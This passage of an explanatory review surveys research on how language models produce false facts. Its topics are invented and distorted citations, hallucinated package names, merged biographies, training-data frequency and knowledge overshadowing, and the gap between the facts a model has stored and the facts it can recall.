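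*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference that listed nine engineers who did write a paper together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume and page range. Other references paired a working identifier with the title and authors of an invented paper. One gave its author's name as "Firstname Lastname", an unfilled template placeholder.

Models can also distort titles. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) used a program to score 69,557 references from ten models from 0 to 100, mostly on the words each title shared with titles in three databases. The program counted any reference below 80 as false. Of the false references, 58% scored 65 or more and were probably real papers, 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, 5% loosely resembled a real title and 6% had almost no resemblance to one. Naser concludes that models mostly distort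 real papers instead of inventing new ones.

Studies of published papers give a different picture:

| Study | Where the references came from | False references judged wholly invented |
|---|---|---|
| Naser | Ten models | 6% |
| Niimi | GPT-4.1 | 20% |
| Denny and colleagues | Published papers on computing education | 43% |
| Ansari | Papers accepted by the NeurIPS AI conference | 66% |

These shares depend heavily on how the researchers found and sorted the references. Naser's program compared each invented title with enormous databases, where a title made of common technical words will resemble something by chance, but it didn't estimate how much resemblance to expect from chance alone. Its highest band of resemblance contains mostly real papers (a second check confirmed 71 of 75), so more than half of Naser's "false" references may be real papers that narrowly missed the cut-off.

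Ansari studied 100 false references that a detection company had found in 53 papers. The company's tool flagged references it could not verify, so it would probably miss many with a real title and one wrong co-author. Ansari also reports that each reference combined at least two kinds of failure, but this was inevitable because the coding procedure assigned every reference a primary and a secondary category.

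*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reports 30 false references in 14 papers. Seventeen of the references had a real title but wrong details, always including some false authors. False authors appeared in all 17 partly because the researchers checked references with real titles only if the authors looked wrong.

Before publication, authors may have corrected or deleted the errors they noticed, and reviewers may have caught others, so the errors in published references may differ from those the models originally produced. Denny and colleagues suspect that published cases are a small fraction of those in submissions.

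Nobody can be sure that a model produced the false references found in print. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that 16 papers gave the same wrong title for "AugMix", a paper on image recognition. They traced the error to a likely source, the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. Ansari found one of the supposedly invented references in an early version of another paper. If a model was trained on that version, it may have recalled the false reference accurately rather than invented it. References that researchers collect directly from models are therefore better evidence of how models store facts than those found in print.

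### Invented package names

Models that write code also invent the names of packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Most programs rely on them. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. This is a security risk because an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with harmful code.

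Few of the invented package names look like spelling mistakes. Only about 13% were within two single-character changes of a real package name, and nearly half were at least six changes away. Because registries contain so many short names, some of the close matches must be coincidences. About 9% of the invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Those cases look more like conflation, since the model attached a real name to the wrong language.

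Models also repeated many of the package names they invented. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back in all ten runs, and in 39% it never came back.

A model can invent the same package name every time without having seen or stored it. Package names follow conventions, such as joining the name of a service to the name of a task. The model can learn the convention, and the request often supplies both words.

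### Biographies that merge two people

A biography can be false even if every sentence in it is true of someone, because it can conflate people who share a name. For example, a biography that describes Michael Jordan as both a winner of six basketball championships and a professor of statistics at Berkeley combines correct facts about two different men.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that FActScore, a common way of grading long answers, misses the error of mixing people who share a name. FActScore splits a biography into separate claims and counts how many a reliable source supports. When Chiang and Lee changed the scoring so that claims about different people could not all count towards the same biography, four widely used open models scored more than 10% lower because they had made this error.

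Chiang and Lee gave the models retrieved documents about the people, and the models could have mixed up those documents. The result therefore does not show how the models store facts about people with the same name, including whether the two men's facts overlap in the weights.

### Overlapping storage or a familiar format

Xu and colleagues saw a similar mixing of supplied text with references when they asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Every reference that Grok 4 gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, and most combined parts of the example papers in the prompt. A model can evidently recombine papers from its prompt, so recombination alone doesn't prove that the originals overlap in its weights.

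Models can also produce convincing references where they know few real papers. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, had four models answer 144 research questions with references, first from any year and then only from recent years. The share of references that the researchers could match to a real paper fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Yet the references remained well formed, and no more than 2.6% had a date outside the permitted range. The models had learned what a recent reference should look like, but they had few recent papers to recall.

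Repeating a question also helps distinguish real references from invented ones. In Naser's study, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper, compared with 29% of those it gave only once. Agreement between models was an even stronger indicator. Only 17% of references given by a single model were real, compared with 96% of those given by three or more. Xu and colleagues likewise found that valid references recurred more often than invalid ones.

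Models seem to assemble most invented references anew each time, with many plausible ways to fill in the parts. If the references were stored whole, they should recur. Invented package names do recur often, perhaps because they have fewer parts and the request narrows the choice further. The variation in references does not rule out interference, though, since a model could mix two overlapping records differently on each run.

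Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states whether a field was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on and between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

A simpler explanation is that each probe received only the hidden states for the text of its own field, so the author probe may have learned to recognize generic surnames, which would not help with titles. Naser trained a classifier on the text of references alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name, and it scored 0.88. The two scores come from different references, but they show that telling a false reference from a real one may not require access to the model's memory.

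Chen and colleagues also tried to change the errors. For each field, such as title or author, they found 30 to 224 units whose activity correlated with errors, out of 1.8 million in the feed-forward blocks, and switched them off. Title accuracy rose from 76% to 83% and author accuracy from 18% to 24%, while switching off random units lowered both. But year and venue accuracy fell when the units for those fields were switched off. The test also used only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. At most, this suggests that a few units contribute to some errors. It doesn't show whether those units mix up real papers or supply likely-looking text.

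The two explanations may apply to different parts of the same reference. GPT-4.1 could hardly have produced "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention" just from knowing how references are formatted, so it must have stored at least the title. The false co-authors might have come from other stored papers or from a general association between those names and the field. A real title with wrong authors is therefore good evidence that the model stored part of the paper's record, but not that this record overlaps with others.

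Better evidence of interference would be a model that confuses papers because they are similar, even when it has seen both many times. Niimi reports something like this in GPT-4.1, which reproduced papers with more than about 1,200 citations nearly word for word but could still conflate highly cited papers whose titles and authors overlapped. Niimi compares these errors to a network settling into the wrong attractor, as the damaged reading networks did. But the study covers only 100 references from one model, and a model that merely guesses the next word could make the same errors, because similar papers contain similar words. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to control which papers a model learns and how closely they resemble each other.

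## Which wrong answers follow from frequency in the training data

Some developers have published the text they used to train their models, so researchers can count how often a subject appears with the right answer and how often it appears with the wrong answer a model gave. If the subject appears more often with the wrong answer, the model may be repeating the more frequent pairing rather than mixing up two stored facts.

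### How frequency affects accuracy

The first large studies tested only whether models do better on common facts. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. The counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

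To test whether rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then trained another on the same data after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

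The documents therefore affect accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show which of their properties matters. A common fact appears in more contexts, in more wordings and alongside more related facts. Deleting every document that mentions Dante and Florence removes all of these at once.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of the subjects in 14,000 questions. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Popularity mattered less for some relations, such as a person's country, which a model can often guess from the name. When a relation had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour.

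Page views only approximate how often a subject appears in a model's training data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled mentions of people, places and things, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did, and better than counts of either alone.

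Even this count left much unexplained. During training, the largest model forgot some facts that had just appeared more than 1,000 times in its data, and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right tended to appear in more passages that named both the subject and the answer outright, instead of using a phrase like "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues did not change the wording of any passages to test whether this was the cause.

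Frequency may matter less in models trained on far more text. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Seventeen were clearly more likely to stick to the true answer when the country was one that people often write about. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Their developer reports training them on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as the Pythia models in the same study were trained on. Perhaps the Qwen models have firmly stored the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries. But Fouilhé and colleagues used a general list of word frequencies, which may not match Qwen's unpublished training data.

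A model can also get a larger share of its statements wrong when the subject is popular. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of known facts about a subject that a model states, and precision, the share of its statements that are correct. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% for the least popular subjects to 47% for the most popular, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. Both rose for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 may have had more related facts to confuse when the subject was popular, or it may have been more likely to add low-confidence details.

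### Words that often appear with the subject

These results concern how many answers are wrong. Similarly, the theory by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in the training data predicts a minimum error rate but not which wrong birthday a model will give.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers with the right ones. They tested GPT-J 6B and three smaller models on facts in 41 relations, and counted the training documents in which each subject appeared with each candidate answer. Some of GPT-J's errors look like a preference for familiar company:

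| Fact asked for | GPT-J's answer (documents shared with the subject) | Right answer (documents shared with the subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | London (246) | Detroit (19) |
| Country where *La Promesse* was made | France (3,420) | Belgium (87) |
| City where Yutaka Abe died | Tokyo (43) | Kyoto (14) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google (5,167) | Nokia (1,744) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. This share was 0% for facts whose right answer appeared in every document that mentioned the subject, and 95% for facts whose right answer appeared in about 1% of those documents.

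Much of this rise is arithmetic, because the less often the right answer appears with the subject, the easier it is for a wrong answer to appear with it more often. Kang and Choi do not report how often a wrong answer picked at random would have done so. But for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, so the model had often seen the two together. Still, in the other 62% of errors, the right answer appeared with the subject at least as often as the wrong one, so raw counts cannot explain most of the mistakes.

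The counts also match words, not the people or things they refer to. Many men are called Tim Mitchell, and "la promesse" is French for "the promise", so some of the documents probably aren't about the musician or the film. If the model merged several Tim Mitchells, the error is a conflation, and we would expect a high count for London.

Following familiar company often produces the right answer. Kang and Choi tried a rule that looked at the possible answers for a relation and picked the one that appeared most often with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when choosing from the same answers. A model that answers "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada may therefore have stored that fact, or only a general link between the two names. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, report that models fine-tuned on a small amount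 of text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact itself. (They are not the group that studied overshadowing.)

Models also tend to represent a relation more regularly when its subjects and answers often appear together in the training data. For some relations, such as a country's largest city, researchers can find one linear formula that turns the hidden state for any subject into its answer. In models with open training data, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 between how well such formulas controlled the model's answers and how often subjects and answers appeared together. The correlation was 0.66 for counts of the subject and 0.59 for counts of the answer. These correlations do not show that frequency causes the regularity.

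Questions contain more than a subject, and other words in them can trigger a wrong answer too. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for the part of a prompt most responsible for each error. They measured the link between a wrong answer and a group of words from the prompt as

link = log [P(answer given these words) / P(answer)]

A program tested groups of words in a prompt by repeatedly replacing the other words, and kept the group most strongly associated with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-4o was given a link to a paper and asked for a summary, but it described a much more famous paper, on a training method called Adam. The link was the main trigger. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when nonsense or a story about a cat replaced the rest of the prompt.

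Sun and colleagues then studied OLMo-7B, whose training text, Dolma, is public. For each trigger, they took the Dolma documents containing its words and calculated the share that also contained the wrong answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The experiments with replaced words are good evidence that the triggers cause the errors, but the link to the training text is only a correlation, because nobody retrained OLMo without those documents.

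### How a common fact overshadows a rarer one

Overshadowing is a more specific version of this idea. When two statements share part of their wording, the model relies on the shared part and gives the more common answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When they asked for male nurses, the list included a woman. Dolma mentions female nurses about 22 times as often as male ones. Because these are a few chosen examples, the group also ran experiments in which it controlled the frequencies.

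The researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one answer was correct more often than the other. In a simple version of the location task, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and every question opened with the same words about where the event happened. The researchers then counted how often the model gave the common answer (Dubai) to the rare question (Istanbul). To allow for models that had not learned even the common facts, they divided this rate by the share of common questions that the model got right. A model that answered 40% of rare questions with the common answer and got 80% of common questions right would have a relative error rate of 50%.

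| Model | Time questions, 10:1 | Time questions, 100:1 | Location questions, 10:1 | Location questions, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 59.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 24.0% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 76.0% |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 23.1% | 50.1% | 32.6% | 67.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 16.5% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 60.0% |

The relative error rate rose with the imbalance in every model. All the training statements were consistent with one another, so the models were not repeating a mistake from their data.

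In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a formula. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which let them vary one quantity at a time:

R = α log(P/P₀)  
R = β log(L/L₀)  
R = γ log(S/S₀)

R is the relative error rate. P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. L is the combined length of the shared and distinct parts, divided by the length of the distinct part. S is the number of weights in the model. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. Each line applies when the other two quantities stay fixed. For example, every tenfold increase in P adds the same number of percentage points to R.

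In the 2024 paper's results on random tokens, Llama-2-7B's rate was 78.5% at a popularity ratio of 10:1 and 100% at 100:1. A straight line between these two points on a logarithmic scale predicts 87% at 25:1 and 94% at 50:1, close to the measured 86% and 96%. But the same line would give more than 120% at 1,000:1, so the rise has to level off.

The length rule predicts that a model can easily miss a short detail in a long question. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, the cat is alive when it is put in the box. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a version in which the cat is already dead. When the question was short, the model correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When the question described the box more fully, the model answered 50%, as in the usual version.

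Curves fitted to random tokens predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences with an average relative error of 8.0%. An error of that size would mean predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. This is a good result given how different the two kinds of text are.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have higher rates than Pythia 410M, but they also differ from it in training data and design. The five Pythia models are a better comparison because they belong to one family. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, their average rate rose only from 77% for the smallest to 82% for the largest, which has about 18 times as many weights. At 100:1, the largest had a slightly lower rate than the smallest.

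The experiments also don't separate repetition from variety. The common side consisted of different statements with the same answer, such as five events in Dubai, instead of one statement repeated five times. A model could learn that the answer to questions worded this way is usually Dubai. Zhang and colleagues call this over-generalisation. In support, they report that the error rate rose when they strengthened weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and usually helps a model to generalise.

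### A worked example, and a way to recover the rare fact

For the two Boardwalk clubs from earlier, the answer to "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk in Manchester?" is Oasis, and the answer to the same question about Sheffield is the Clash. Only one of the 11 words differs, so if each word is one token, L is 11. Suppose the Manchester fact appears 100 times in the training text and the Sheffield fact 4 times, so that P is 25.

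A model that ignored the city would see 104 statements with the same wording, 100 of which lead to Oasis. It would give Oasis a probability of 96% for either club. A model that used the city fully would get both right. Now suppose that a model is in between, and takes 40% of its prediction from the full question and 60% from the shared wording. For the Sheffield club, the probabilities are

Oasis: 0.6 × 100/104 = 0.58  
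The Clash: 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/104 = 0.42

The model's top answer is Oasis, even though it has encoded the right answer, the Clash. If the two facts were equally common in the training data, the same blend would give the Clash 70%. The model also looks reliable on the Manchester question, where it gives Oasis 98%.

This blend is a simplification, but it helps interpret the law. If the weight on the full question stayed at 40%, a change from 10:1 to 100:1 would raise the relative error rate only from 58% to 60%, whereas Llama-2-7B's rate on location questions rose from 51% to 74%. In this picture, a greater imbalance both shifts the model's guess and makes the model rely less on the words that distinguish the two questions. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar, that training compresses the distinct part into the shared one.

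Their remedy, CoDA (a form of contrastive decoding), changes how the software picks the next token and leaves the weights alone. It hides one word of the question at a time and checks how the model's predictions change, which helps it to identify the word the model is neglecting. It then scores each likely answer by

score = log P(answer given the full question) − log P(answer given the question without that word)

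With "Sheffield" hidden, the model in the example gives Oasis 96% and the Clash 4%. Oasis scores log(0.58/0.96) = −0.5, and the Clash scores log(0.42/0.04) = 2.4. The Clash scores higher because the word "Sheffield" makes it 11 times as likely (before rounding). CoDA considers only answers with at least 1% of the top answer's probability, so that it doesn't pick a very unlikely word just because that word's probability rose.

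On the group's own test of invented facts, CoDA raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on time questions from 41.4% to 65.0%. Since the method adds no information, the model had probably encoded many of the rare facts that it failed to produce. The evidence isn't conclusive for any single answer, because anything that the neglected word makes more likely scores higher, and in the example that could be another Sheffield band.

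CoDA also did well on two public tests, but these measure whether a model follows its prompt, not whether it can recall a rare fact. In one, the model must finish a proverb with an unusual word given in the prompt. In the other, it must follow a passage that contradicts what it has learned.

CoDA's gains on ordinary trivia were small. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on one set of questions and from 22.1% to 24.3% on another, but fell by one to two points on two tests of general knowledge and common sense. Either overshadowing causes few everyday errors, or CoDA misses many of the errors it does cause.

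### What memorised text adds

Frequency has its simplest effect on text that a model can repeat word for word. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that exact recall rises with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and with the logarithms of the passage's length and the model's size. Zhang and colleagues point out that their law of overshadowing has the same form. Repetition may also make a model more likely to produce a passage when the question calls for something else.

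The proverb test shows this second effect. One prompt asks for a quotation that ends in "thoughts" and supplies the beginning, "Actions speak louder than". With ordinary decoding, Llama-2-7B gave the requested ending for only 28.8% of such proverbs. Earlier work with the same test found that larger models were more likely to repeat the familiar version.

A model can reproduce training text exactly without having stored it, for example by continuing "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10, 12, 14". *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorised text into three kinds. Models recite passages that appear many times in the training data, such as a famous speech. They reconstruct predictable text, such as a number sequence or a standard legal notice, by continuing the pattern. They recollect other passages that appear only rarely. Recollection is the best evidence of storage, since neither repetition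 nor an obvious pattern explains the match.

A copy with a few changed words is harder to interpret. The model may have stored most of the passage and filled the gaps with likely words, much as Brown and McNeill's students might have remembered only part of "sextant". If so, the new words should usually be more common than the ones they replace. Or the model may have stored the whole passage but produced a different word with a probability close to the original's, perhaps because the software picked at random. Then the original word should rank second in the model's predictions, and running the prompt again should often restore it.

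A third possibility is that the altered version was in the training data. People misquote famous lines, and a model that repeats a popular misquotation may have memorized it accurately. Researchers can check for this only if they can search the data.

### Mistakes that different models share

Models trained on similar text should share errors that come from the text. Separately trained models should seldom share errors that come from an accident in how one network arranged its facts, because training starts from random weights and two networks are unlikely to develop the same accidental overlaps.

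Language models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. On 160 of them, every model was wrong. Each of these 160 questions had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among them at random, the most popular would have been chosen by about 23% of the models. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, with the questions spread fairly evenly in between.

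*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, so that agreement on right answers could not inflate the result. Models agreed substantially more often when they came from the same developer, shared the same basic design, or were more accurate.

Shared training data could explain much of this. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections of text that different groups had assembled separately. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each collection, and the correlations between pairs of rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others, so models trained on different collections may still lack the same facts and favour the same common alternatives.

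Models can also make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests for reasons other than shared training data. Some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may be more likely to choose them when they err, so these models would agree even if they had learned from different text. The answer key may also be wrong, so an official answer that 37 models unanimously reject is worth checking.

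Models also make similar errors on questions whose answers they could not have memorised. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose outcomes might have been in the training data left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. These models evidently share ways of judging as well as facts, so a shared error does not have to come from how often words appear in the training data.

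Errors that different models share are evidence against one kind of interference, in which unrelated facts happen to overlap in a particular network. They are much weaker evidence against interference between similar facts. Any large collection of text describes Happy Mondays and Oasis as Manchester bands, so separately trained models could give them similar hidden states and confuse them in the same way.

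## Telling stored facts from missing ones by re-asking and hinting

Outsiders can rarely search the training data of a leading commercial model or examine its weights, but they can ask it more questions. If a model cannot name the band that first played at the Boardwalk, but can when given more context or the first few letters of the name, the fact was probably in its weights all along. However, a hint can also help a model guess a fact it never stored.

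### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built their test from Wikipedia, which most developers probably train their models on. They had a language model pick facts from the opening paragraphs of articles and write questions about them, then dropped facts whose questions were ambiguous or trivial, or had several right answers. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

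Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. Both begin with the article's text up to the answer, an average of 116 words. In one, the text breaks off after "along with bassist" and the model has to continue it. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the item that comes later in the article (here, Bobby Paterson), and two are reverse questions, which ask for the item that comes first (Love and Money). In each pair, one question is worded closely to the article and the other more casually. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

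Each of 13 models answered every question eight times. The grade for a question is

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions, and it "knows" the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers tested recall both with and without thinking, where thinking means writing out reasoning before answering. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts.

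Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for each model:

| Model | Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | Recall failure: encoded, not known even with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, known without thinking | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
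| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But when answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. By this count, most of their errors are failures of recall.

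In the Gemma family, recall improved with size. Without thinking, the smallest model recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. Recall failures did rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the largest had encoded five times as many facts, so there were many more facts it could fail to recall.

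### How the test widens the gap

A 116-word passage is a strong hint. The one about Love and Money gives the year and city in which the band formed, the names of the other three members and the missing person's instrument. These details could revive a weak memory or help a model guess. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma model could complete only 14% of the facts from the same passages. But a more capable model is also better at guessing. Researchers could measure guessing by using passages about events after the model's training ended, since every right answer would then be a guess.

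The scoring rule also widens the gap, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two passage questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four recall questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without a passage, would count as having encoded 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and as knowing 66% (0.9⁴). These figures are similar to the real results, even though the passage doesn't help this model. In practice, a model tends to pass or fail all the questions about a fact together, so the rule has a smaller effect than in this example.

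GPT-5's results show roughly how much the rule matters. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. The direct questions give the fairest comparison because they ask for the same answer as the passage questions. On those alone, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts, about half the 35% under the full rule. Recall failures are still common by this measure, but the headline figure of a quarter to a third also includes facts the model could produce in only one direction.

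### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were three of the smaller Gemma models, which often had not encoded the rare facts.

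However, encoding rates this close to 100% leave little room for a gap between rare and popular facts, and the relative difference is much larger among the failures. In Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to go unrecalled once encoded (36.7% against 15.4%). Rarity therefore affects encoding too. Even so, recall failures cause most of the errors on rare facts. The model has encoded but fails to recall about 35% of all rare facts, compared with 5.5% that it has not encoded.

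The direction of the question also matters. Lukas Berglund and colleagues documented the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?" One explanation is that models are trained to predict what comes next. An article about Oasis names the band before the Boardwalk club, so the model gets practice in predicting the club from the band but little in doing the reverse.

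Calderon and colleagues found lower recall for reverse questions than for direct ones in 12 of the 13 models. When the models could choose from four options, nine did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. Once "Oasis" is listed as an option, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, without needing a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Recognising the answer but not producing it shows that the model holds the fact in some form, but does not show that the reverse link exists.

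Some of the options are also easy to rule out. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four choices.

Unlike direction, wording had no significant effect on success rates in 104 comparisons between the two phrasings of a question, after correction for the number of tests. Two phrasings can have the same success rate while failing on different facts, so this result does not contradict the many studies in which a small change to the prompt changes the answer.

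### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact such as a bassist's name, even though there is nothing to work out. In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

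Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so a right one turns up more often by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by noting that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Or it might help the model find the fact itself.

More variety could produce an occasional right answer but not a steady run of them. Thinking made the models trained for it more consistently right, so variety cannot be the main reason for their improvement. The Gemma models, which the researchers only told to reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right most of the time.

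Inference is harder to rule out. A model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, so inference should also work better on encoded facts. The researchers prefer the third explanation mainly because their questions need no chain of reasoning.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of the reasoning helps models answer correctly. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and asked each question up to 100 times. With reasoning on, all three were more likely to produce the right answer at least once, and for one model on one set of questions the chance nearly doubled. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones.

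One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to match the reasoning's length. On a set of difficult questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, close to the 27.9% it reached with real reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the benefit came partly from the extra length, not just from switching the reasoning mode on. Each additional token gives the network another pass through its layers before answering. The benefit stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

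In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement that reasoning had made in the model's chance of being right at least once over repeated attempts. Meaningless text of about the same length helped much less.

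For example, without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With filler text in the prompt, it named the seventh king. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named the tenth, Birendra. The list resembles the passages that Calderon and colleagues used to test encoding, except that the model wrote the list itself. The list also rules out nine wrong answers, so the improvement may not come entirely from better access to the fact.

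Recalled facts can also mislead the model. On the same difficult questions, 41.4% of the answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. A smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. The false facts therefore probably contributed to the wrong answers, although an attempt that starts badly could produce both.

Asking a question 100 times also makes lucky guesses more likely. A model that guessed a person's birthday at random would have about a 24% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. If reasoning makes the guesses more varied, it could raise the share of questions answered correctly at least once without improving recall. The higher accuracy on single attempts is therefore better evidence that reasoning helps.

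Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They conclude that the models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that further training that rewards correct answers can improve this.

### Supplying the first token

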